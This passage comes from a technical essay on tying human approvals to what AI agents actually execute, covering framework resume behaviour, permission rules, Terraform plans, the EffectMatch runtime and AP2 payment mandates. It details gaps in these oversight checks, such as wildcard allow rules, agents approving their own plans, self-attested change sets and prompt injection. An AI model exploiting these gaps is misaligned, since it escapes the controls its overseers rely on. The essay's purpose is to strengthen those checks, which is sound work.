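The obvious remedy is to compute the digest over the whole set. Hossen calls an approval sound if it covers every repository file that the run is configured to read, and exact if it also covers no others. A standing approval tied to the whole set would have needed renewal at about one commit in ten, while one tied to a full snapshot would have needed it at every commit. Renewals would have been much less frequent in the projects with policy files (20 of 1,034 commits) than in those with reusable workflow steps (131 of 277).

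Somebody also has to choose which files an approval covers, and agents don't always choose consistently. In June 2026, Hossen asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, to produce approval records that could cover several files. The agents computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 records, and 59 records covered every file they should have. But in eight runs of the same deployment task, Claude Code chose four different sets of files. In two of those runs, it included none of the 42 Terraform files that defined the deployment.

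Newer models may choose more consistently, but a digest still doesn't show whether the list behind it is complete, so a checker that trusts the agent's list can't detect an omission. Hossen recommends that the checker compute the digest itself and take the list from a source it can verify. That source could be a manifest in the repository, a rule that includes whole directories, or the deployment tool's record of its inputs. Terraform, for example, can save a plan together with the configuration behind it and carry out that plan later.

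### Pausing and resuming a run

Approving an exact command is useless if the runtime works out the arguments again after the user has answered. Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, often do this. To wait for a person, a framework saves the run and stops, perhaps for days, then restarts from the saved state. In LangGraph, a popular framework, developers divide the agent's work into functions called nodes. LangChain, the company behind it, documents that a paused node restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. Strands Agents also reruns the tool or hook that asked for approval. In CloudWeGo's Eino, the node runs again with an empty input unless the developer saved the original one.

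Suppose a single LangGraph node lists the directories that match `2025-*`, asks the user to approve deleting them and then deletes them. When the user answers, the listing runs again and this time finds thirteen directories. The user's "yes" then applies to a list they never saw, even though the developer expanded the asterisk before asking. If the node uses a language model to write the command, the model may write a different one the second time.

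In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer describes running into this with nodes whose work should run exactly once so that a person can verify it. To guarantee that, the developer would have to split each node in two. The first would do the work and save the result, and the second would ask the person about that result and then use it. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools that saves a snapshot of the parameters before it sends the approval request.

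Saving the arguments isn't enough if other code can change them before the runtime loads them again. If an approval is only a "yes" attached to a run, it applies to whatever arguments the run contains when it resumes. Kodathala and colleagues tested nine agent runtimes for this and reviewed the released code of a tenth, OpenClaw. Two of the ten have two approval mechanisms each, so the results have twelve rows. In eight rows, they could measure whether an approval fixes the call. A runtime passed if no program could change what executes, either by resuming the run or by writing to the saved state. It failed if a program could change what executes just by resuming the run. Edits by the approver did not count against it.

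| Runtime | What executes after approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The approved call; the runtime rejects a resumed run with different arguments | Pass |
| AutoGen, code approval | Exactly the code that the person approved | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK, for connecting agents to outside tools | The arguments that the server kept | Pass |
| Google ADK | The approved call, unless another program has changed the stored session | Partial |
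| LangGraph | Whatever arguments the saved state contains on resumption | Fail |
| Agno | Whatever arguments the saved state contains on resumption | Fail |
| Pydantic AI | The arguments in a message history that the caller supplies | Fail |
| CrewAI, check before each call | The arguments as later checks have left them | Fail, low severity |

Three rows passed, one was partial and four failed. The audit covers each runtime's documented approval feature. A careful team can close several of the gaps by storing approvals with a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume the run. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor are proprietary, and Kodathala and colleagues did not test them.

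Limiting an approval to a single use was also unreliable. In five of the seven rows where the researchers could test it, an approval worked only once per run, but it worked again after the run was restored to an earlier saved state. The approval was only a flag in that state, with no nonce or expiry, so restoring the state also restored the unused approval. The two mechanisms that passed, in CrewAI and AutoGen, require a new approval for every call.

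None of the runtimes produced a signed record that an outsider could check. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft specification, proposes a format for such a record. The approver signs the exact action, and others can verify the signature without trusting the agent's operator.

In its documentation, LangChain also tells developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, because they may have changed. This is good advice, and it fits with literal binding as long as the new information can only be used to stop the call. If the code puts the new price into the call and continues, it executes something the user never approved. When an outside system manages approvals, LangChain says a changed request needs a new job and must not reuse the old one.

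### From one call to similar calls

Exact approvals become tedious when an agent runs the same tests forty times a day, so most products offer to save the user's answer. The saved approval is often broader than the command the user saw. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, and one of the options is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". This option saves a rule that allows `npm test` with any arguments in all future sessions in that repository. Claude Code offers it only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, so an attentive user can at least notice the asterisk.

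The asterisk in these rules stands for any text, including spaces, whereas the one in a shell command stands for part of a file name. Suppose the owner of the build server copies `rm -r /srv/cache/2025-*` into an allow rule, intending to permit exactly that command. Claude Code reads it as a pattern that also matches this one:

```
rm -r /srv/cache/2025-01 /srv/logs
```

If the audit logs from variation C are in `/srv/logs`, the owner has approved their deletion in advance. Another check might still block the deletion. For example, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that no allow rule can approve deletions of certain critical paths.

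Rules can also be too narrow. Anthropic warns that patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. For example, a rule that allows `curl` to fetch pages from `http://github.com/` does not match the same address with `https`. A rule that blocks a command may likewise miss the same program in another form, and Anthropic advises against treating it as a security boundary.

Codex compares lists of arguments instead of text. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that a rule matches the beginning of a list, so allowing `["rm", "-r"]` would cover every deletion that starts that way. Codex splits a simple chain of commands and checks each part, but it treats a script with a wildcard or a variable as a single call. The cleanup command contains an asterisk, so it would not match the `rm` rule. Codex can also suggest rules, which OpenAI tells users to review carefully before accepting.

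In OpenClaw, what "always allow" covers depends on the tool. For a shell command, it covers the exact arguments in the directory where the user approved them. For an outside tool connected through MCP, it covers that tool with any arguments. For a scheduled job, it covers one exact command in one version of the job, and OpenClaw prompts the user again if even one byte changes. By default, the scheduled approval lasts until somebody revokes it. Exactness is less reassuring over such a long period, because a nightly job whose command contains a wildcard could delete different directories every night under the same approval.

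ASU's "allow similar" option is much stricter. The gateway writes the rule from the approved call. It caps an amount, limits the length of free text and keeps every other argument fixed. Recipients, accounts, paths and web addresses can never vary. The rule applies to one tool in one session, with an expiry and a maximum number of uses. Its digest goes into the challenge as *g*, so the user's passkey signs the rule as well as the call. A rule could let an agent make several small payments to the same supplier, but a rule written for deleting one directory couldn't let it delete another.

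AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* similarly recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, making it revocable, and requiring fresh confirmation for riskier operations. It advises against approving all future operations of a given type, because that removes human oversight from the whole class.

Narrow rules take work to maintain, though, and people give up on them. *Stop asking me* (2026) is one developer's account of writing more than 80 patterns for Claude Code and spending a week experimenting with colons, spaces and wildcards. When the prompts continued, the developer replaced the patterns with a broad allowance. This is a single case, and the developer notes that something else, such as a change of directory, may have caused the prompts. But it illustrates how a strict system can end up with weaker rules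 than a moderate one. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, at least, Claude Code now starts in a mode where a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions.

### The same command on a changed disk

Even a perfect match guarantees only which command runs. If the colleague in variation A had saved the test data inside an approved directory, as `/srv/cache/2025-06/fixtures`, instead of creating a thirteenth directory, the expanded list would still contain the same twelve names. The working directory, environment and executable would be unchanged, and the digest would match. `rm -r` would then delete `2025-06` and everything in it, including the only copy of the test data.

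The runtime could add a digest of everything inside the twelve directories, but it would have to read 210 GB to compute the digest and again to check it. This would also go beyond literal binding, because the runtime would be checking the state of the disk. It usually can't check the state of an outside service at all. The runtime can ensure that it sends exactly the request the user approved, but the result, including side effects such as the database trigger in the invoice example, depends on the service's code and data.

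To protect the test data, the runtime must compare the files the command would delete with the files the user agreed to lose.

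## Approving the resulting change

That comparison takes two lists. Before the user answers, a program lists the files the command would delete. When the command runs, a program lists the files it is actually deleting. The first list is what the user accepts, so it is the approved change set. For the twelve cache directories, it might have 40,000 entries, each with a file's path, size and modification time. The user sees a summary by directory, but the program compares every entry, so it catches the test data in `/srv/cache/2025-06/fixtures`. It doesn't have to read 210 GB of data, because the file system stores sizes and modification times separately from the files' contents.

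### Where the predicted change comes from

Some tools work backwards from the desired result. An engineer who uses Terraform describes the servers and networks they want, and Terraform works out the steps. *terraform plan command*, a documentation page from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, explains that the command reads the current state of existing objects, compares it with the description and proposes changes to make the two match. Because every step comes from its own code, a planner like this doesn't have to predict what an arbitrary script will do, which no algorithm can do reliably. But it can plan only the kinds of change that somebody has programmed, and nobody has written a planner for everything an agent might type into a shell.

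For a shell command, the system can instead do a trial run in a copy of the environment and list what changed. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard. They saved the state of a virtual machine, tried each action the agent was considering, took screenshots and restored the machine. In completed tasks, fewer than 1% of the live states differed from what the trial had shown, mostly because a web page's colours or advertisements had changed. A shared build server is less predictable than a test machine, and a copy of its disk is out of date as soon as a colleague saves a file.

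A database can carry out a group of writes as a transaction, which other users don't see until it commits and which the database can undo until then. A program can therefore inspect the real result before it takes effect, which is better than inspecting a copy. But an open transaction usually locks the data it has changed, so it can't stay open for long while waiting for someone to approve it. Transactions work best when the approval already exists and a program only has to check the result against it.

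A third-party website offers none of these, but the system can still use a language model to predict what an action will do there. Researchers call a model used this way a world model.

### How useful learned forecasts are

Variation C, in which the agent deletes logs needed for an audit, closely resembles an example in *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026). In the example, an agent cleans up some logs, which looks harmless at the time, but later audits can no longer trace what happened. The paper's guardrail, SafePred, uses a language model to predict, before each action, the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term consequences for the task. The model checks both predictions against a list of written safety policies. If it predicts a violation, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action.

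Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent running on GPT-4o, with a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, as the forecaster. On OS-Harm, a set of safety tests for desktop agents, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies from 87% to 99%. On WASP, where attackers hide instructions in web pages, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more of the OS-Harm tasks, 35% instead of 22%. The long-term forecast seems to matter, since compliance without it was 93.1% on tasks whose risks appear only later, about the same as with no guardrail. The quality of the forecaster also seems to matter, since four weaker models reached only 92% to 94% on OS-Harm.

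SafePred did much less well in a test by another group. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, tried it on websites with deceptive designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. On pages with one deceptive feature, the unwanted outcome occurred in 28.4% of runs with SafePred and 29.5% without it. The rates were 55.9% and 54.4% on pages with several such features, and 38.1% and 37.5% on a separate set of shopping tasks. Yang and colleagues had to adapt SafePred to these benchmarks, which may have weakened it, but a guardrail that forecasts consequences ought to do well on this kind of problem.

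In their main example, which has the same structure as variation A, the user asks for a purchase and the agent presses the checkout button, which is the right action. But the site has quietly added a warranty to the basket, so the action has an effect the user never asked for. Yang and colleagues built a defence called Veer that looks for the condition causing the unwanted effect and changes it before the agent acts, here by removing the warranty. Veer cut the three rates to 4.5%, 14.7% and 0.3%.

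Even a perfect forecast may not help if the model can't use it. Nguyen and colleagues gave their agents real screenshots of where each of three possible actions would lead, up to three steps ahead, and had a language model choose among them. When the agent also had a tutorial for the task, the screenshots made no significant difference. On 360 everyday desktop tasks, the strongest model tested, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 71.0% without the screenshots and 70.1% to 72.3% with them. Without a tutorial, another model gained 3 to 4 percentage points from seeing two steps ahead. An AI model classified 2,116 failed runs, and the most common problem was that the agent misjudged whether the task was finished, even though it had seen the real outcomes of its options. The study measured success, not safety, and Nguyen and colleagues note that larger models, or models trained to reason about such screenshots,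 might do better.

The form of the forecast is a bigger obstacle to effect binding than its accuracy. SafePred's forecasts are sentences, and ordinary code cannot test whether a sentence matches an approved change set. A forecast like "this may make a later audit impossible" could be very useful to a user deciding whether to approve, but it can't serve as the record that the runtime enforces afterwards.

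### What a prediction leaves out

Terraform marks some of the gaps in its predictions by showing "(known after apply)" for values that only the cloud service can choose. In HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, which creates a server on AWS, one of these values is whether the server gets a public internet address, so anyone who approves the plan approves the server with or without one.

A preview leaves other gaps unmarked. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* notes that some settings are write-only, so Terraform can set them but can't read their current values. A service may also have gained features that Terraform's plugin for it doesn't cover. A trial run on a copy has the same weakness wherever the copy differs from the original. If somebody copies an invoice database without its triggers, the preview will show one change where the real update makes two.

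Messages are hard to preview because a trial run that sends a real email has already done the thing that needed approval. Cutting the copy off from the network prevents this, but it can also make the preview inaccurate. For example, a script that uploads the logs before deleting them may stop at the failed upload, so the preview shows no deletion even though the real run would delete all the logs.

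Disclosure is even harder to handle because it can leave the disk unchanged. If the agent reads the audit logs and sends them in a web request, a list of changes to the disk will be empty. A system can deal with this only by blocking the request or counting outgoing data as a change. The preview itself can also leak data. According to HashiCorp, a saved Terraform plan contains passwords and other sensitive values in readable form, even when they are hidden on screen.

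A comparison of before and after also doesn't show how the change is made. Some objects don't allow a particular setting to change, so Terraform destroys the object and creates a new one. In HashiCorp's tutorial this happens to a harmless generator of random names. If it happened to a database, the new one could have the same name, size and settings but none of the records. Terraform warns the user by marking the object with `-/+` and listing the actions as "delete" and "create". But an approval record that kept only the final settings would match both an update and a replacement that lost all the data.

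One remedy is to record each write instead of the net difference. Suppose an agent marks an invoice as paid and then changes it back to pending. The net difference is empty, although another program may have sent the money in between. A list of writes includes both changes, so a check would detect them. The same check would reject the work of an agent that made a typing error and corrected it, so somebody has to decide in advance which kind of record suits the task. Neither kind reveals harm that builds up over several approved steps.

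### Three ways to enforce an approved change

The simplest way to get the approved result is to use the one that the preview already computed. The system commits the open transaction, or replaces the original with the trial copy. Because nothing runs a second time, the result can't differ from what was approved. This works well for a single file that nobody else edits. On the build server, however, replacing the live disk with a cleaned copy from before lunch would erase everything that colleagues had saved since.

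Terraform uses a second method for saved plans, comparing values while it carries out the plan. The reviewer approves the saved plan, and HashiCorp promises that Terraform will make only the changes listed in it.

Terraform first checks whether the plan is out of date. It keeps its record of the infrastructure as a series of numbered snapshots. A reply in a thread on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that each plan stores the number of the snapshot it started from and an identifier for the series. Both must match the latest snapshot when somebody applies the plan. HashiCorp's hosted service also discards an unconfirmed plan as soon as the recorded state changes, and sometimes after a few weeks even if it hasn't. But the number goes up only when Terraform writes a snapshot, so if an engineer changes a server through the cloud company's website, the plan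 still passes as current.

Terraform also plans each change twice. The user approves the first plan, and Terraform computes the second during execution, when the values that depended on other objects are available. HashiCorp requires every value stated in the first plan to be identical in the second, but a value the first plan left open may become anything of the right type. The provider, the plugin that connects to the cloud service, then makes the change and returns the new state. Terraform compares this state with the second plan by the same rule and reports an error if they don't match.

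By then the provider has already changed the cloud service, so this last comparison can report a wrong result but can't prevent it. HashiCorp's *Data Consistency Errors* says that for providers built with an older toolkit, Terraform by default only writes a warning to a log, which most users never turn on. The error can also be a false alarm. HashiCorp's *Provider produced inconsistent result after apply* describes cases in which Terraform creates an object but then can't find it, often because the service takes a moment to show new objects.

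When somebody runs `terraform apply` with a saved plan, Terraform applies the plan without asking for confirmation, even if it deletes resources. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing it the plan file as approval. An agent that can run this command can therefore approve its own plan. To prevent that, a team has to keep the cloud credentials away from the agent and have a separate service apply the plan, after checking that its digest matches that of the plan a person approved.

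The third method is to hold the change back until a program has compared it with the approval. For the disk cleanup, a deletion tool could first move the twelve directories into a closed holding area on the same disk, which is quick because the data isn't copied. The tool then lists the files in the holding area and compares them with the approved change set. If the lists match, it deletes the files. If it finds the test data in `2025-06`, it moves everything back. The colleague might briefly find the directory missing, but the data survives.

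### Invoice 4711

EffectMatch, the runtime that Zhang and colleagues built, applies this third method to databases and other services. They write *A* for the approved change set, which appeared above as *Δ*, and *E* for the changes the system observes. Both are lists that keep duplicates, so that two identical payments count as two. For the invoice described earlier, the approved change set is:

*A* = { invoice 4711, status: pending → paid }

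The agent then proposes an SQL command that makes this update. The runtime proceeds as follows:

1. It ties *A* to the current state of the task and to a single execution. If somebody blocks the vendor after the approval, the approval lapses, even though the update would still produce exactly the approved change.
2. It checks the database's permissions, triggers and functions for every route by which the command could have a lasting effect. For each route it needs a way either to record what passes through or to block it.
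3. It runs the command in a transaction and leaves the transaction open.
4. It collects a record of every write, which includes the notification that the database's trigger inserts.
5. It compares the two lists. The observed changes are *E* = { invoice 4711, status: pending → paid; insert notification for 4711 }, which is not equal to *A*.
6. It rolls back the transaction. The invoice is still pending, and the notifications table is still empty.
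7. It saves the rejection in a journal. Other programs that were waiting for the payment, such as one that reconciles the accounts, read the journal and don't start.

A runtime that relied on the command's own report of success would have committed both writes and let the reconciliation begin.

Whether the rejection is useful depends on what the notification does. It might email the vendor that payment is coming, or it might only add a line to an unread log, but EffectMatch rejects the change in both cases. If the trigger fires on every update, EffectMatch will block every invoice until someone removes the trigger or adds the notification to *A*. This is tiresome, but it does mean that a person learns about the trigger and decides what to do about it.

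If the lists had matched, the runtime would have issued a permit for that one transaction. Just before the commit, it rechecks the permissions and the recorded writes, then uses up the permit. Like ASU, it marks the approval itself as used before the command runs.

The comparison has three possible outcomes:

- **Exact:** the system has observed every change within the observation boundary, and *E* = *A*.
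- **Diverged:** it has observed every change within the boundary, and *E* ≠ *A*.
- **Indeterminate:** it can't establish that it observed every change.

Without the third outcome, an incomplete record could look like a match. If the audit had missed the notification, *E* would have contained only the update and the comparison would have succeeded. So the runtime must first use the check in step 2 to establish that its record is complete. If it finds a route it can neither record nor block, it refuses to run the command.

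For the databases in these experiments, people set up that boundary in advance. For each task, they registered between 11 and 13 tables, including some the task didn't need, along with the permitted triggers and functions. They also blocked access to the network and to other databases, which is how EffectMatch deals with disclosure, since it can't list what an outsider has learned. The arrangement also relies on administrators not to change functions or outside restrictions while a command runs, because the final check catches only some of these changes.

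The lists can be too coarse even within the boundary. Zhang and colleagues let each deployment choose what to compare. The simplest invoice check counts one update to the invoices table and one insertion into the notifications table. This catches the extra notification but would also accept an update to the wrong invoice. Similarly, counting can't distinguish a correct import of 200 customers from one with a wrong name. For the main experiments, the researchers compared the actual values.

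### Promotable, mediated and opaque backends

Most payment services can't hold back a change the way a database can, so the money may already have moved once the request is sent. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide backends, the systems that carry out an agent's requests, into three classes.

| Class | What the runtime controls | Examples | What happens after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotable | It can hold the finished change, inspect it and then commit or discard it | Database transactions, replacing a whole file at once, services with a draft that somebody publishes later | The runtime discards the change before it takes effect |
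| Mediated | It has the only access to the service and writes each request itself from *A* | A payment service that recognises and ignores repeated requests | The change remains; the runtime records the mismatch and stops dependent work |
| Opaque | It can restrict the requests that pass through it, without full control of the service | An outside service that can't hold changes or recognise repeats | The change remains; the runtime records what it can find out and stops dependent work |

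The class depends on the setup as well as the service. If the agent has its own password for the payment service, the runtime no longer controls all access to it, so the backend is opaque rather than mediated. On an ordinary disk, `rm` deletes files immediately, but the deletion tool with a holding area would make the cleanup promotable.

With a mediated backend, most of the protection comes before the request is sent. The runtime generates a new request from *A* instead of forwarding the agent's, so any field that the agent added disappears. In 20 test runs with an unapproved extra field, the field never reached the service. The runtime can't control what the service then does internally. It can only read back the result and compare.

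If the connection drops after the runtime sends a payment but before the answer arrives, the vendor may or may not have the money. In the tests, a program that simply tried again paid twice in every run. EffectMatch recorded the outcome as indeterminate, sent nothing more and held up the work that depended on the payment. Somebody then has to find out whether the payment went through, and a second attempt needs a new approval.

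Opaque backends get the weakest protection. Zhang and colleagues tested one that produced an extra, unapproved effect. EffectMatch detected the effect in all 20 runs and stopped the next step, but the effect remained. In a related experiment, the runtime changed a GitHub issue and then read back its title, text, status, labels and assignees. It detected every case in which somebody else had changed the title in the meantime, but it couldn't identify who had made the change, and it left GitHub as it was.

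When EffectMatch checks the result, it prevents a wrong database update but detects a wrong payment only after the money has gone. An approval screen should show which case applies, because a user who expects a rollback will read the details less carefully.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues took twelve tasks from a public collection of shopping, customer-support and travel problems. Before running anything, they wrote each task's approved change set from the customer's request, the initial data and the business rules. They then replayed correct tool calls but introduced faults by omitting a write, repeating one, altering a value or changing an unrelated field. The fault produced a wrong result in 117 runs, and EffectMatch rejected all of them. Those runs were 39 different cases repeated three times each, so they are weaker evidence than 117 different cases would be.

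Of 36 runs with a repeated write, 27 still ended in the approved state because doing the operation twice had the same result as doing it once. EffectMatch accepted those 27 and rejected the other nine. A simpler safeguard, which discarded the work whenever a tool reported an error, accepted all nine wrong results and discarded twelve correct ones.

A larger comparison covered 206 tasks, with three runs each. EffectMatch accepted all 618 clean runs and saved no wrong result from the runs with faults. The simpler safeguard ended with the right state in only 597 clean runs, because in the other 21 the agent's calls included an error that it recovered from. The approved change sets came from earlier clean runs of the same calls. These results therefore show that EffectMatch raised no false alarms when given the correct change set, but they leave untested whether people could write a correct one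 for each task.

Hidden writes are the strongest argument for checking results. In tests on three database tasks, the SQL command stayed the same while triggers added a write, dropped a row or altered a value. AgentSpec, a system that applies rules to each call, used a rule about which tables a command may write to. It rejected all nine runs in which an unapproved write was visible in the command, but accepted all 27 wrong results caused by triggers. EffectMatch rejected all 27.

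No rule about the call could have done better, nor could a more capable reviewer who saw only the request. The researchers also built 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, but one case in each pair had a hidden harmful effect. An approver that reads only the request must give both cases the same answer, so it can't approve the harmless one without also approving the harmful one. Given only the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol approved 8 pairs and held back 30, which stopped 30 harmful cases but also 30 harmless ones. A check of the actual result distinguished the harmful case from the harmless one in all 38 pairs.

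A plain database check could catch these hidden writes too, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, if it had the same approved change set and the same complete record. They therefore removed EffectMatch's parts one at a time to see what else each contributes:

| Part removed | Situation | With the part | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of *E* with *A* | Faults in the twelve tasks | 117 rejections | 117 wrong results saved |
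| Complete record of changes | An extra write | 20 rejections | 20 extra writes committed |
| Check on who supplied *A* | *A* comes from an untrusted source | 20 rejections | 20 acceptances |
| Single use | Somebody reuses an old approval | 20 rejections | 20 duplicate effects |
| Link between the permit and the checked result | The check covers an invoice marked "paid"; the commit uses one marked "cancelled" | 20 rejections | 20 wrong commits |
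| Fresh check of permissions before the commit | The database gains a permission during the run | 20 rejections | 20 commits under changed conditions |
| Saved decision | A dependent step is waiting after a mismatch | 20 steps blocked | 20 steps run |

Comparing *E* with *A* would miss several of these failures. In the third row, the two lists match, but the approval is still worthless. In the sixth, the committed data is also correct, but the database no longer meets the conditions under which the runtime's record was complete.

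Three live agent setups, two with a DeepSeek model and one with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on six tasks in 108 runs, half of them with EffectMatch. The agents reached the correct result in every run, and EffectMatch saved it in 51 of its 54 runs. In the other three, the agent did not call the tool that ends a task, so its correct work stayed in the private copy. The researchers then made the surrounding program end the task automatically, and three reruns succeeded. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often EffectMatch would catch an agent's mistakes in practice, because no agent produced a wrong result. The evidence that it catches mistakes comes entirely from faults that the researchers introduced.

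A check on the goal alone would miss unrequested changes, as a separate set of tasks from ToolSandbox, another public benchmark, shows. The researchers took simple requests, such as switching off the wifi, and added a reminder that nobody had asked for. EffectMatch rejected all 12 runs, while the benchmark's own success test passed them all because it checked only for the requested change.

Checking adds little time. Across 18 business tasks, it made the local work about 4.35 times slower, but this added only roughly one millisecond. For a database operation with five changes, checking permissions and other routes raised the total time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. An agent often spends seconds on a single call to its language model, so nobody would notice these delays. The figures exclude delays from remote services, and a check that has to list 40,000 files would take longer.

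### Who writes the approved change set

Suppose that in variation C the agent writes *A* itself. It proposes to delete 200 GB of logs and declares "removal of 200 GB of logs" as the approved change. The command runs, the observed changes equal *A*, and the outcome is exact. This shows only that the agent predicted its own command correctly. Zhang and colleagues call such a check self-attestation and also rule out letting the agent report *E*. In their design, the task's owner or the application supplies *A*, the backend supplies the evidence for *E*, and the runtime compares *A* with *E*.

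One of their tasks illustrates why *A* needs a source other than the call. A customer who ordered a phone and a phone case wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled. The phone has arrived, but the case has not shipped. A call to "cancel order" does not specify which item to keep, how much to refund or by what method. The researchers' specification derives these details from the order. It requires cancelling the case, refunding its price of 35 to the original payment methods and leaving the phone unchanged. When they changed the refund to 36 in a test, EffectMatch rejected the result. An agent that miscalculated the refund as 36 and then wrote its own *A* would have approved it.

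Previews fall somewhere in between. In the disk example, a trusted program could work out the 40,000 files from the agent's command and show them to the user. The agent doesn't write this list, but its command still determines what is on it. If the user reads the summary and recognises the cache, their approval adds a judgement that the agent didn't make. If they approve without looking, *A* is only what the command would have done at that moment. The check will still protect test data that arrives later, as in variation A, but not the audit logs if they were in the preview from the start.

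For invoice 4711, a preview might have worked better than a specification written in advance. A trial run on a faithful copy would have fired the trigger, so the notification would have been on the list. The approver could then have accepted it, and the payment would have gone through the first time.

Writing *A* from the request takes work, and requests aren't always clear enough. Zhang and colleagues chose twelve tasks because their requests specified every detail, and they wrote each specification by hand. In one database task, the detailed instructions implied a final count of nine employees but a later sentence gave ten, so the researchers had to choose which to use. They wrote specifications for only three of the 21 database tasks in that collection. Ten of the rest needed more setup or further business rules, and five required the agent to create things like functions or triggers,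 which the system didn't support.

Writing these rules is worthwhile for a company that handles a thousand refunds a day, because it can reuse them, but nobody will write them for a one-time disk cleanup by an agent. For work like that, the approved change set will almost always come from a preview, and its value depends on whether the user notices what is in it.

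## Approving a goal written as testable conditions

An agent can't preview an action until it has a specific one to take. If somebody asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, the purchase may be weeks away, and the buyer may be asleep when the time comes. The buyer can instead approve the goal in advance, written as constraints, which are conditions that ordinary code can evaluate as true or false. The agent may then take any action that satisfies all the constraints.

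A program can enforce intent binding when the goal is written as testable conditions. The conditions are hard to write because code tests them literally, and they rarely cover everything the person wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one of the most detailed designs of this kind.

### Direct and autonomous purchases in AP2

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls its approval records mandates. Every purchase needs a checkout mandate for what the agent is buying and a payment mandate for the money. A closed mandate applies to one specific checkout, while an open mandate contains constraints that a later checkout must meet.

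In direct mode, the user is present and approves the final checkout:

1. The agent fills a basket. The merchant turns it into a checkout, a signed document that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. It passes both to a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model.
3. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user, confirms who they are, for example by fingerprint, and signs both with the user's key or that of the agent's provider.
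4. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which verifies it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current basket and requests the money.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout before it takes the payment. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

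This is literal binding. It resembles dynamic linking for bank payments but covers the whole checkout.

The two mandates are linked by a digest of the merchant's signed checkout document, *J*. Both contain *h = H(J)*, so if the merchant raises the price by a cent, *J* and *h* change and neither mandate matches the new checkout. The credential provider sees the amount, the payee and *h*, but not the basket. It could try to guess the basket by computing digests of likely ones until one matched. To prevent this, AP2 requires the merchant to use a signature method that includes randomness, so the same basket gives a different digest each time.

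In autonomous mode, the user signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate on the trusted surface, then leaves. Both mandates contain constraints and the agent's public key, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task. When the agent finds a suitable checkout, it writes the closed mandates, signs them with its own key, and presents them together with the open ones. Each closed mandate includes a digest of its open mandate, so nobody can pair it with a more permissive one.

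The merchant checks the constraints on items and sellers. The credential provider checks the constraints on the payment, as does the card network if it is involved. A constraint that the checker doesn't recognise counts as failed. The agent shows each checker only the parts of an open mandate which that checker needs, so if the buyer would accept any of ten shops, the chosen shop doesn't learn about the other nine.

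The last step is literal binding in both modes, because the merchant and the credential provider always receive closed mandates for one exact checkout. In autonomous mode, however, the agent chooses that checkout, and the user has approved only the limits on the choice. The merchant has an interest in finding that its own sale is within those limits, but if the buyer disputes the purchase, someone else can repeat the check from the saved mandates.

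### Why the agent must wait for a rejection

An open mandate isn't tied to one checkout, so an agent could try to use it twice. Suppose it caps a payment at $200. The agent signs closed mandates for a $199 pair of shoes, then signs another set for a second pair. Each purchase is under the cap, but the buyer pays $398.

AP2 therefore doesn't allow the agent to present an open mandate again until it has a rejection receipt, which is a signed statement that the previous attempt failed. If the connection drops and no receipt arrives, the agent has to wait, because the first order may have gone through.

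It is less clear who enforces this rule. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or message redirects an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Yet the agent is the one that has to follow the rule. AP2 suggests putting the agent's signing key behind ordinary code that checks each closed mandate, and it requires that the receipts be protected from changes by the language model. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, so if an attacker gets past the code that guards the key, the protocol doesn't require anyone else to stop the second purchase.

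### What the constraints can express

AP2 defines ten types of constraint, two for checkouts and eight for payments:

| Constraint | What must be true | Depends on earlier payments |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The seller is on the list | No |
| Line items | The basket contains the required quantities of acceptable products and nothing else | No |
| Amount range | The payment is in the stated currency and within the range | No |
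| Allowed payees | The recipient of the money is on the list | No |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list | No |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The company that starts the payment is on the list | No |
| Execution date | The payment date is within the stated period | No |
| Reference | The payment is for a checkout made under the matching open checkout mandate | No |
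| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within any limit | Yes |
| Budget | This payment and all earlier ones together stay within the total | Yes |

Most of these are simple comparisons. Line items take more work, because one product may satisfy several of the buyer's requirements. Let *qᵢ* be the quantity that requirement *i* asks for, and *cⱼ* the quantity of product *j* in the basket. The basket passes if the code can find whole numbers *xᵢⱼ* ≥ 0, with *xᵢⱼ* = 0 wherever product *j* is not acceptable for requirement *i*, such that:

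*Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = qᵢ* for every requirement, and *Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = cⱼ* for every product

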